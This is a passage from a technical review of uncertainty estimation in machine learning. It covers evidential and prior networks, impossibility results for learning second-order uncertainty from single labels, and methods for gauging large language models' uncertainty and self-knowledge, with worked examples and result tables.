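where $D$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\nu$ is a large number and $\gamma$ is the weight of the unfamiliar inputs. With $\nu = 100$, the target for a scan labelled "cast" is Dirichlet(101,1), and the target for an unfamiliar image is Dirichlet(1,1).

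The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and its direction greatly changes which output fits best. Suppose a group of scans is truly ambiguous, so that half have the target Dirichlet(101,1) and half Dirichlet(1,101). The 2018 version measures the divergence from the target to the output, and the single Dirichlet that best fits both targets has parameters of about 0.21 each. Nearly all its weight lies close to 0 and 1, as if every scan were clear. With the same labels but the opposite direction, which Malinin and Gales adopted in 2019, the best fit is Dirichlet(51,51), which correctly concentrates near 50%.

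Evidential deep learning uses no unfamiliar inputs. Its loss averages the squared error over the Dirichlet and adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for departing from the flat Dirichlet. With two labels, if $\theta$ is the probability of a cast, $m$ its average and $y$ the label, the loss is

$$2\big[(m-y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)\big] + \lambda\, D\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1})\big)$$

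The variance appears as a pure cost. Without the penalty, the best variance is therefore zero, whatever the labels are.

### Why the labels cannot teach the spread

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that this problem is not specific to squared error. Take $N$ scans that the network cannot tell apart, with labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and let $Q$ be the distribution it reports for them. Averaging an ordinary loss $L$ over $Q$ gives

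$$\sum_{n=1}^N \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,y_n)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^N L(\theta,y_n)\Big] \ge \min_\theta \sum_{n=1}^N L(\theta,y_n)$$

The expression is linear in $Q$, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value it averages. The best $Q$ therefore puts all its weight on the single best $\theta$. Whether 6 of 10 scans need a cast or 600 of 1,000 do, the network minimizes the expression by reporting exactly 0.6 with no second-order uncertainty.

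Applying the loss to the average of $Q$ instead cannot distinguish between distributions with the same average. For example, Dirichlet(6,4) and Dirichlet(600,400) have the same average, so they have the same loss on every possible label. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends both results to regression and to counts. For counts, the loss on the average does single out the one distribution that fits the counts best, but that distribution need not match the uncertainty about their true rate.

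Bengs and colleagues point out that their theorems cover only the losses proposed so far. However, no loss that uses one label per scan can train a network to report the distribution of label probabilities within a group, because a group of ambiguous scans produces the same labels as an even mixture of clear ones. Two labels per scan would remove this obstacle.

The penalty prevents the collapse to a point, but it brings its own difficulty. With log-loss and a share $r$ of positive labels, the best distribution is

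$$\mathrm{Beta}\Big(1+\frac{r}{\lambda},\ 1+\frac{1-r}{\lambda}\Big)$$

The number of labels does not appear in it. The table compares this with Bayes' rule from an even prior:

| Labels for scans of one kind | Bayes' rule | Standard deviation | Penalised loss, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 positive | Beta(6,6) | 0.139 | Beta(6,6) | 0.139 |
| 500 of 1,000 positive | Beta(501,501) | 0.016 | Beta(6,6) | 0.139 |
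| 900 of 1,000 positive | Beta(901,101) | 0.010 | Beta(10,2) | 0.103 |

The two agree only if $\lambda = 1/N$. Bengs and colleagues explain that Bayes' rule uses the prior once, while the penalised loss applies it again for every training example, so its influence does not shrink as data accumulate. In the last row, the prior also pulls the average down to 83%, although 90% of the scans were positive. Lowering $\lambda$ as the dataset grows would help with a single coin, but then the designer sets the uncertainty by hand. With scans, the designer would also have to decide how many training scans count as the same kind.

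The simulation in the same paper does not illustrate this point well. A flat distribution would have an entropy of 9.97 bits. With $\lambda = 1$ and a fair coin, the entropy of the reported distribution fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000. For penalties of 0.1 and above, the results depend almost entirely on $N/\lambda$. For example, the entropy is 6.53 bits both for $\lambda = 0.1$ with 100 tosses and for $\lambda = 10$ with 10,000. One would expect this if the penalty counted once for the whole dataset. The theorems are unaffected because they concern a penalty on every example.

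### Comparing the reports with a reference

Jürgens and colleagues judged the reported spread against a reference distribution, the predictions an ordinary network would make if it were retrained on new training sets. They generated inputs between 0 and 0.5, with yes-or-no labels whose probability followed a sine curve between 0.5 and 0.9. They trained small networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and estimated the reference from 100 fresh training sets. They then compared the reported spread with the reference on inputs from 0 to 1, so half of that range lay outside the training data.

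Without a penalty, the averaged loss gave distributions with almost no spread, as the theorem predicts. A penalty widened the distributions, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially outside the training range. The loss on the average gave wide distributions in the run shown, but another run on the same data could look very different. In a longer experiment with 40 runs, the Dirichlet parameters under the averaged loss were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

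Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an uncertainty budget, because its weight fixes the total uncertainty over all training examples. Their theorem is weaker than this description suggests. They prove only that the report differs from the reference for some penalty weight and some input, so a well-chosen weight might still match it. Their experiment is better evidence, since none of the six weights they tried, from 0 to 0.5, came close. Like the reference that Jiménez and colleagues used, this one leaves out errors that all the networks share, and Jürgens and colleagues do not claim that it is the true epistemic uncertainty.

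Shen and colleagues derive what a sufficiently flexible network would learn from unlimited data. For the reverse divergence with log-loss, the target at input $x$ is a Dirichlet with parameters $1 + \nu\,p(y \mid x)$, where $\nu = 1/\lambda$. These parameters sum to $K + \nu$, so an ideal evidential network would report the same total evidence for every familiar scan, including kinds that are rare in the training data. Any differences that a trained network reports between familiar scans must come from imperfect training. The formula gives no target for inputs outside the training data.

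Yet Shen and colleagues conclude from experiments on real datasets that these networks are often good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs despite their poor estimates of uncertainty. This is possible because detection depends only on how inputs rank by estimated uncertainty. To improve the estimates, they propose training several networks on resampled data and then teaching one evidential network to imitate the spread of their predictions. The impossibility proof does not apply to this method, since the evidential network learns from label probabilities rather than labels, and they report better results than with existing evidential methods. But the imitation can be no more accurate than the networks it copies, and training those networks uses much of the computation that an evidential method would otherwise save.

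### Evidence from density

Another approach ties the spread to how common the input is in the training data. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) compresses each input to a short list of features $z$, estimates the density of the training data at $z$, and uses $n(x) = N_H\,\mathrm{density}(z)$ as the evidence. The final prediction is a weighted average of a prior and the network's own prediction. If the prior is worth 2 observations at 50% and the network predicts 90%, evidence of 98 gives 89%, while evidence of 0.5 gives 58%.

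A density must integrate to one, so raising it around the training data lowers it elsewhere. Charpentier and colleagues prove that scaling up almost any input without limit drives its evidence to zero and returns the prediction to the prior, whereas ordinary ReLU networks become certain. The proof requires that the features keep changing as the input grows, and like other results about magnified inputs, it has little bearing on a child's scan. If training on adults leads the network to ignore the faint line in a child's bone, the child's scan can have the same features as an adult's and receive just as much evidence.

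The constant $N_H$, which determines the total amount of evidence, is also a design choice. Charpentier and colleagues scale it with the number of features because this worked well in practice. The density can rank inputs by familiarity, but it does not determine how far the label probability might be from the prediction.

### Three replies from 2026

In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the method a Bayesian derivation by treating the evidence as imaginary observations. They show that the log-loss version of the training objective approximates a posterior in which each label counts $\tau$ times, with $\tau = 1/\lambda$. This applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to only one label at a time, so the posterior for a scan labelled "cast" is Dirichlet(1+$\tau$, 1) whether the training set contains ten similar scans or ten thousand.

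Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a full Bayesian treatment would include uncertainty about the weights, which evidential learning replaces with a single setting. They also accept the critics' finding that the reported uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. They call this distributional uncertainty and reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the weights. Their derivation explains what the penalty does but gives no reason to choose any particular $\tau$. The choice of prior strength $W$, which replaces $K$ in $u = W/S$, is equally open. A ten-label network with 10 units of evidence reports an uncertainty of 0.5 if $W = 10$ and 0.17 if $W = 2$, and the literature they cite includes recommendations for both values.

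*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) replaces probability with possibility theory. A possibility function has a maximum of 1 instead of a total of 1, and a set of hypotheses is as possible as its most plausible member. In the toy network, where predictions of 95%, 5% and 50% have posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the possibilities are 1, 1 and 0.5. If ten more weight settings fit as well as the third and also returned 50%, the probability of that prediction would rise from 0.2 to 0.73, but its possibility would stay at 0.5. Taking a maximum also avoids the integral over all weights, and complete ignorance can be expressed naturally by making every prediction fully possible.

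This gives the network a well-defined target, which evidential learning lacked. To compute it, Ni and colleagues assume a network flexible enough to fit almost anything. It could then change its prediction for one training scan without fitting the others any worse, so the possibility of a prediction $p$ for a scan with label $y$ comes down to $p_y$. The loss in their published code has the same gradient as

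$$\max_p \log\frac{g(p)}{p_y}$$

where $g$ is the possibility function that the network returns. At its peak $m$, $g$ equals 1, so the loss is at least $-\log m_y$, the ordinary log-loss of the peak. Narrowing $g$ brings the loss closer to this bound. For ambiguous scans it averages 1.39 nats when both parameters are 1, 0.86 when they are 2 and 0.72 when they are 10, and the bound is 0.69. The pull towards a single point is back, and a penalty with an adjustable weight has to counteract it. Ni and colleagues report results as good as or better than those of other second-order predictors, including on detecting shifts, but their loss does not escape the problem that Bengs and colleagues found.

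Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) accept the problem in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* but defend the method as a useful heuristic, an argument they take from Meinert and colleagues. Their model computes the probability of a click on a search result as the product of the item's relevance and the chance that a user looks at its position, with a Beta distribution for each factor. They prove that their objective is also maximised when the distributions collapse to a single point, and they use an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep some spread.

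In simulations with known answers, their best training method produced distributions centred near the true position effects. It also predicted clicks better than a model without second-order uncertainty. These results support using the method to find good averages. They note that no standard test exists for the widths, and they judged the distributions of the five position effects by eye. If the spread depends on when training stops, it may still rank cases usefully, but its size has no fixed meaning. Their setting could offer something better, because the same item often appears several times. If items with similar features share one distribution, their repeated clicks contain information about its width.

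### Sets of probabilities

Some researchers conclude that using a distribution over probabilities already means assuming too much knowledge. They propose instead a credal set, which contains the probabilities that remain acceptable, without weighting them. If nothing were known about a scan, the set would contain every probability of a cast, from 0 to 1.

Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, obtains credal sets from random-set networks, which can assign weight to groups of labels. Suppose the labels are "cast", "splint" and "nothing", and the network gives 0.5 to "cast", 0.3 to "cast or splint" and 0.2 to all three. The probability of a cast is then at least 0.5, the weight on "cast" alone, and at most 1, because every group with weight includes "cast". The probability of a splint lies between 0 and 0.5. Dividing each group's weight equally among its members gives a single prediction,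 in which the probability of a cast is about 72%. Ten labels have 1,013 groups of two or more, so Manchingal selects a small number of them by clustering the training data.

Sets of probabilities make decisions harder. If an unnecessary cast has a loss of 1 and failing to apply a needed one has a loss of 4, applying a cast is the better choice whenever the probability that it is needed exceeds 0.2. An interval from 0.1 to 0.9 includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the decision needs a further rule, such as minimizing the worst-case expected loss.

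The impossibility argument also applies to networks that predict sets of labels. One can train a random-set network to predict whether each group of labels contains the correct one. With an ordinary loss, the best prediction is the probability that it does. The prediction for "cast or splint" then equals the sum of the predictions for "cast" and "splint", which leaves no weight for the group itself, so the interval shrinks to a point. Any width that remains must come from limited training or from other terms in the loss.

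The evidence under shift is encouraging but indirect. When Manchingal rotated a handwritten 3, the network's uncertainty was low up to about 30 degrees in either direction and high beyond that. But this uncertainty was the entropy of the single prediction, which an ordinary network also provides. The widths of the sets, which are more relevant, were small for familiar CIFAR-10 photographs and varied a lot for house numbers and landscape scenes. Across several kinds of model, set size was also almost unrelated to the confidence of the prediction, so it doesn't just duplicate first-order uncertainty, but random noise would be unrelated to confidence too.

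A score for sets has to balance accuracy against size, because the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the truth. Manchingal's score adds the distance between the set and the correct label to a penalty for the set's size. The evaluator must again choose the weight of that penalty, and this choice can affect which model ranks best.

### Learning to predict the error

Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), which Moksh Jain, Salem Lahlou and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives up on distributions. As Bengs and colleagues describe it, a second model predicts how much worse the main model's expected loss is than that of the best possible predictor:

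$$\text{excess loss}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat p(x),Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(p^*(x),Y)\big]$$

Here $\hat p$ is the main model's prediction and $p^*$ is the true label probabilities. With log-loss, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If the true probability of a cast is 0.9 and the model returns 0.6, the expected loss is 0.80 bits, of which 0.47 are unavoidable, so the excess is 0.33. Estimating this excess is a form of error prediction. Its advantage over measuring disagreement between ensemble members is that it includes errors all members share.

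The first term can be learned from labelled cases that the main model has not trained on, but the second is harder to learn. Suppose the model returns 0.6 for a group of scans in which half have a true probability of 0.3 and half 0.9. The average loss is 0.97 bits, of which 0.30 is excess. If every scan had a true probability of 0.6, the average loss would still be 0.97 bits, but the excess would be zero. With one label per scan, the second model cannot distinguish these cases unless it can separate the two halves, and then it could also correct the prediction. DEUP is more reliable where labels contain no noise, as in the simulations of car bodies, because all the error is then excess.

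### What each method needs from outside the training data

The methods also differ in what they need to know about unfamiliar inputs before they meet them:

| Method | Data from outside the training distribution | What determines the uncertainty there |
|---|---|---|
| Prior networks | Unfamiliar inputs, without labels | Resemblance to those inputs |
| Evidential deep learning | None | How the network happens to extrapolate |
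| Density-based evidence | None | Density of the learned features |
| Imitation of an ensemble | None required, but unlabelled inputs would help | The ensemble's disagreement, if the imitation extends that far |
| Possibilistic training | None | How the network happens to extrapolate |
| Random-set networks | None | How the network happens to extrapolate |
| DEUP | Labelled cases, if it is to learn how errors grow there | Errors on those cases |

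Charpentier and colleagues object to prior networks on the ground that real anomalies are varied, rare and often unknown in advance. Training a prior network with house numbers as its unfamiliar inputs teaches it to return a flat distribution for house numbers, but not for a child's scan. A hospital could train it on unlabelled scans of children, but the network would then learn to report maximal uncertainty for all of them, including those it would have classified correctly. With labelled scans of children, DEUP could learn which predictions fail, though the hospital could also use those scans to retrain the classifier.

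## Do language models know when their own answers are unreliable?

The classifiers in the earlier sections choose from a fixed list of labels, but a large language model (LLM) answers in text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), samples one, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is a poor measure of whether the answer is right, because many wordings share a meaning. If a model splits its probability evenly among twenty ways of naming the same actor, each wording gets only 5%, even though all of the probability goes to that actor.

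Distribution shift is also harder to define for LLMs. Children's scans are new to a classifier trained only on adults' scans, but developers train LLMs on so much text that outsiders can rarely tell whether it covered a given subject. Researchers therefore usually define the shift relative to the much smaller dataset they used to fine-tune the model. Many also use only multiple-choice questions, where the options serve as labels and the usual definitions of uncertainty still apply.

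The three main ways to estimate an LLM's uncertainty are to put a posterior on a small part of its weights, have the model estimate whether its answer is right, or compare several of its answers. Only the posterior gives a distribution over answer probabilities that represents doubt about those probabilities.

### A posterior over a few added weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune an LLM. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

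$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, setting $r = 9$ means training 73,728 numbers instead of almost 17 million. Approximating a posterior over the added weights is computationally feasible, which it usually isn't for the whole model.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes $A$ and $B$ random. Each is a function of a small random matrix, 9 by 9 in the main tests, plus some noise. Variational inference learns the distribution of these small matrices during fine-tuning. Each draw gives a slightly different LLM, and the final prediction averages the predictions from four draws. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as with ordinary LoRA, and prediction about 2.8 times as long.

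The draws can return different answer probabilities, so the method is a second-order predictor. But the draws all share the original weights, so every draw may repeat an error learned in the original training, such as a false claim about engineering.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, on elementary science questions. They then tested it on two other sets of school science questions (small shifts) and on exam questions from four other fields (large shifts). The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points:

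| Test questions | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace approximation | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary science (familiar) | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| School science, harder set | 22.2 | 9.4 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| School science, easier set | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Computer science | 34.2 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 38.4 | 16.1 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| Law | 35.2 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 16.5 |
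| Health | 34.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

A Laplace approximation, fitted to the added weights after ordinary training, was better calibrated than Bayesian-LoRA on the familiar questions, on both small shifts and on engineering. Even temperature scaling did better than Bayesian-LoRA on engineering. Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest error on computer science, law and health. Lin and colleagues conclude that methods applied after training work well when the test data resemble the calibration data, and that Bayesian training holds up better under large shifts.

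Three fields out of four is modest support for that, and the comparison is noisy. Temperature scaling cannot change which answer a model ranks first, but its accuracy on engineering was 44.4%, compared with 41.2% for ordinary LoRA, so the two figures must come from different trained models. The scores also depend only on the averaged prediction, so they don't measure whether the draws disagree more about law than about elementary science.

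*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, a master's thesis (Li, 2025), applies Bayesian methods to a different small part of an LLM, the router. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router scores them and picks a few for every token. Li's model had 3 billion weights and used 8 of the 40 experts in each layer at a time. Adding a little noise to the router's input often changed which experts it picked. The sets picked with and without noise had an average overlap of only 0.65, where 1 means identical sets. Li gave the scores in the most sensitive layers a Gaussian distribution that depends on the token, which raised the overlap to 0.90 in the best version.

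On elementary science questions, this version lowered the calibration error from 25 points to 1.5, with almost the same accuracy. On medical questions, it lowered the error from 18 points to 2, but accuracy also dropped from 55% to 49%, which is hard to reconcile with Li's conclusion that calibration improves without any loss of accuracy.

Li also tested whether a model fine-tuned on elementary science could identify medical questions as unfamiliar. The AUROC, using the entropy of the final prediction as the score, rose from 0.76 with the ordinary router to 0.85 with the best Bayesian one. The variance of the router's scores did slightly worse than this entropy for all three routers that provided both. That variance measures uncertainty about which experts to use, not about the answer's probability, so it is not second-order uncertainty about the answer either. Another router learned a single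 number that set how randomly it chose experts, but using that number to detect medical questions worked no better than chance (AUROC 0.51). According to Li, the training loss pushed the number down despite a penalty meant to keep it up, much as ordinary losses push evidential networks towards zero spread.

### Asking the model whether it is right

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked for the probability that the answer was true. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but with poor calibration.

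*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) uses "confidence" to mean how sure a model is that its answer is right, so estimating confidence is error prediction. For questions with one settled answer, this single number can provide more information than it could for X-rays, because the true probability that an answer is right is either 0 or 1. For example, if a model has a calibrated confidence of 70% that a given city is the capital of Australia, this implies a second-order distribution with weight 0.7 on 1 and 0.3 on 0.

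This no longer works when the outcome is open or the question is ambiguous, because 50% confidence could then come from a fair coin toss or a guess between two birth years.

Early tests measured whether models recognise questions that nobody can answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA. The models had some ability to recognise such questions, and instruction tuning and examples in the prompt improved it, but they remained considerably worse than people. Those models are now old. Recognising unanswerable questions is also a different skill from knowing when one's own answers are unreliable, since a question can have a well-known answer that a particular model never learned.

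*AwarenessBench* (2026) tests the skill more directly by asking a model whether it has the knowledge to answer a question. The model makes this judgement separately from its answer, so it cannot rely on the reasoning it wrote while answering. A "yes" counts as accurate if the model answers correctly, and a "no" if it doesn't. Each question is sampled five times.

This score depends on both how well a model judges its own answers and how many it gets right. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and always replies "yes" when asked if it is right scores 90%, though its replies don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It outscores a model that answers half the questions correctly and accurately judges 80% of both its right and its wrong answers, which scores 80%. On an unfamiliar subject, the always-"yes" model's score would fall with its accuracy, even though it judged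 its answers the same way. An AUROC would avoid this problem, because the always-"yes" model would get 0.5 on any subject.

The probability that a model gives to its chosen option is also an estimate of how likely that option is to be right, so the tests on law and engineering show how well a model predicts its own errors on unfamiliar subjects. With ordinary LoRA, accuracy was 78% on elementary science and 37% on law. If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, average confidence was about 88% on elementary science and 73% on law, so it fell by only about a sixth while accuracy fell by more than half. With Bayesian-LoRA, accuracy on law was 38% and confidence, estimated the same way, was 54%, which is better but still far from reliable. These figures come from a single small model, and larger and newer ones may do better.

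### Disagreement among answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Suppose three of ten answers are "Sterling Holloway", two are "It was Sterling Holloway" and five are "Scarlett Johansson". The entropy is 1.49 bits when the answers are grouped by wording and 1 bit when they are grouped by meaning.

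This is still first-order uncertainty. All ten answers come from the same weights, so they only approximate the one distribution that those weights give. As with the 50% for the X-ray, we can't tell whether the model doesn't know the answer or the question has two correct answers.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example: "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Holloway for the 1967 film and Johansson for the 2016 film. One can try to separate doubt about which film is meant from doubt about who voiced the snake by rewriting the question for each film and asking again. The paper describes an earlier method, ICE, that averages the answers over several such clarifications.

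The mutual-information formula also applies here, but its terms mean different things. If the model names Holloway for one film and Johansson for the other, each time with certainty, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and the individual predictions have none. The whole bit comes from disagreement between clarifications and reflects the question's ambiguity. If the model instead gives each name a probability of one half for both films, the disagreement is zero and the bit reflects missing knowledge. Disagreement between ensemble members counts as epistemic uncertainty, but disagreement between clarifications is the part that more training would not remove.

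Tang and colleagues add that the ambiguity a model can act on depends on what it has learned. They distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can produce with non-negligible probability. The snake question has a world ambiguity of 2, but a model that has learned only about the 2016 film has a model ambiguity of 1.

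The method prompts the model several times for all plausible answers and merges answers with the same meaning. For each candidate, the model writes a clarified question that should have only that answer, then answers the clarified question several times. The method keeps the candidate if it is the most frequent answer and its share of the answers is above a threshold. If several candidates remain, the model should ask the user what they meant. If one remains, the model can answer, and if none remain, it should abstain.

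In seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, the method recovered the set of answers better than its rivals. However, it cannot detect an error that the model repeats consistently. For example, a model that always names the wrong actor for the 1967 film will write a question about that film, give the wrong name again and keep that answer. The method also returns a set of answers, not a distribution over their probabilities.

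Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous does not always reveal what it knows. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) reports that models often deny that a name has other meanings, even when other tests show that they know them. Mixtral, for instance, answered that "Eagle Creek" could refer only to a place. Tang and colleagues also cite work by Su and Cardie on a different failure, in which models recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it but otherwise just answer it.

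### Reading uncertainty from inside the model

In-context learning, where a model has to infer the task from worked examples in the prompt, is another source of uncertainty. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si et al., 2025) treats it as Bayesian inference, with the examples as training data and the task as the unknown parameter, so the usual split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty applies.

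Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, try to read the inferred task from the model's internal signals. Their method, developed at POSTECH in South Korea, works on attention heads, the parts of an LLM that move information between tokens:

1. They give the model prompts in which the examples have shuffled labels. They replace one head's signal with its average over correctly labelled prompts and measure how this changes the probability of the right answer. They keep the 20 heads with the largest effect.
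2. For a new prompt, they add up the signals of these heads at the last token. The sum, which they call a self-function vector, stands for the task as the model has understood it from this prompt.
3. They add the vector to the model's internal state about a third of the way through its layers and record the new prediction.
4. The entropy of that prediction is the aleatoric estimate. Subtracting it from the entropy of the original prediction gives the epistemic estimate.

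In theory, one should average over many vectors, as if they were samples from a posterior over tasks. In practice, Chung and colleagues use one, because using more changed little. They acknowledge that treating these vectors as posterior samples is indirect. A single vector gives no spread, so the method is not a second-order predictor, despite its Bayesian derivation. The epistemic estimate could also be negative, if adding the vector makes the prediction less certain.

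Their tests change one source of uncertainty at a time. Flipping the labels of some examples should raise aleatoric uncertainty, while rephrasing the question and inserting special characters should not affect it. The table gives the rank correlation between each uncertainty measure and the amount of each change, with Llama-2-70B before the slash and Qwen2.5-7B after it. A good aleatoric measure has a high correlation for flipped labels and a correlation near zero for altered questions.

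| Measure | Flipped labels | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| Self-function vector | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.03 / 0.29 |
| Total entropy | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.08 / 0.30 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.09 |

The self-function vector did best in both tests on Llama. On Qwen, it responded to altered questions almost as strongly as total entropy, so it hardly separated the two kinds of uncertainty. Its success on Llama with altered questions is also limited evidence, because even total entropy barely responded to them, which left little epistemic uncertainty to separate out.

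### Is the Bayesian framework the right tool?

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* that the field has concentrated on accuracy on large image and text datasets and neglected other needs, such as knowing how uncertain a prediction is, choosing what to learn next and working with scientific data. They consider Bayesian methods well suited to these needs, accept that serious obstacles remain, and propose combining the methods with large pre-trained models. Bayesian adapters are one such combination and a good example of where Bayesian methods are useful, because fine-tuning datasets are often small enough to leave the added weights uncertain.

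In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-Language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) object to dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. They point out that popular definitions of the two contradict each other, and argue that the division loses its meaning in a conversation. In the snake question, for example, no amount of training data would reveal which film the user has in mind, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, yet one follow-up question removes it. They propose studying what users leave unsaid, how a model can ask about it, and how it can express doubt in words, as in "Holloway in the 1967 film, but I'm not sure about the 2016 one", which is more useful than a single number.

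The two positions are compatible to some extent, because Bayesian inference doesn't require a division into exactly two parts. If $C$ is what the user means and $w$ the weight setting, the entropy of the answer $Y$ splits into three:

$$H(Y) = \underbrace{I(Y;C)}_{\text{ask the user}} + \underbrace{I(Y;w \mid C)}_{\text{learn more}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid C,w)\big]}_{\text{remains}}$$

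Suppose the user is equally likely to mean either film. Every member of an ensemble is certain that the answer for the 1967 film is Holloway. For the 2016 film, half the members are certain that it is Johansson and half are certain that it is another actress. The total entropy is 1.5 bits. Asking the user which film they mean would remove 1 bit on average, and learning more about the 2016 film would remove the other 0.5.

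The calculation needs a list of what the user might mean, and for open-ended questions the model usually has to generate that list. Tang and colleagues found that even the strongest model they tested produced far fewer valid answers than the questions had. If no member of the ensemble has learned of the 2016 film, the list will omit it, just as the X-ray classifier's labels omitted "bone tumour". All three terms are then zero, and the user gets "Sterling Holloway" with full confidence.
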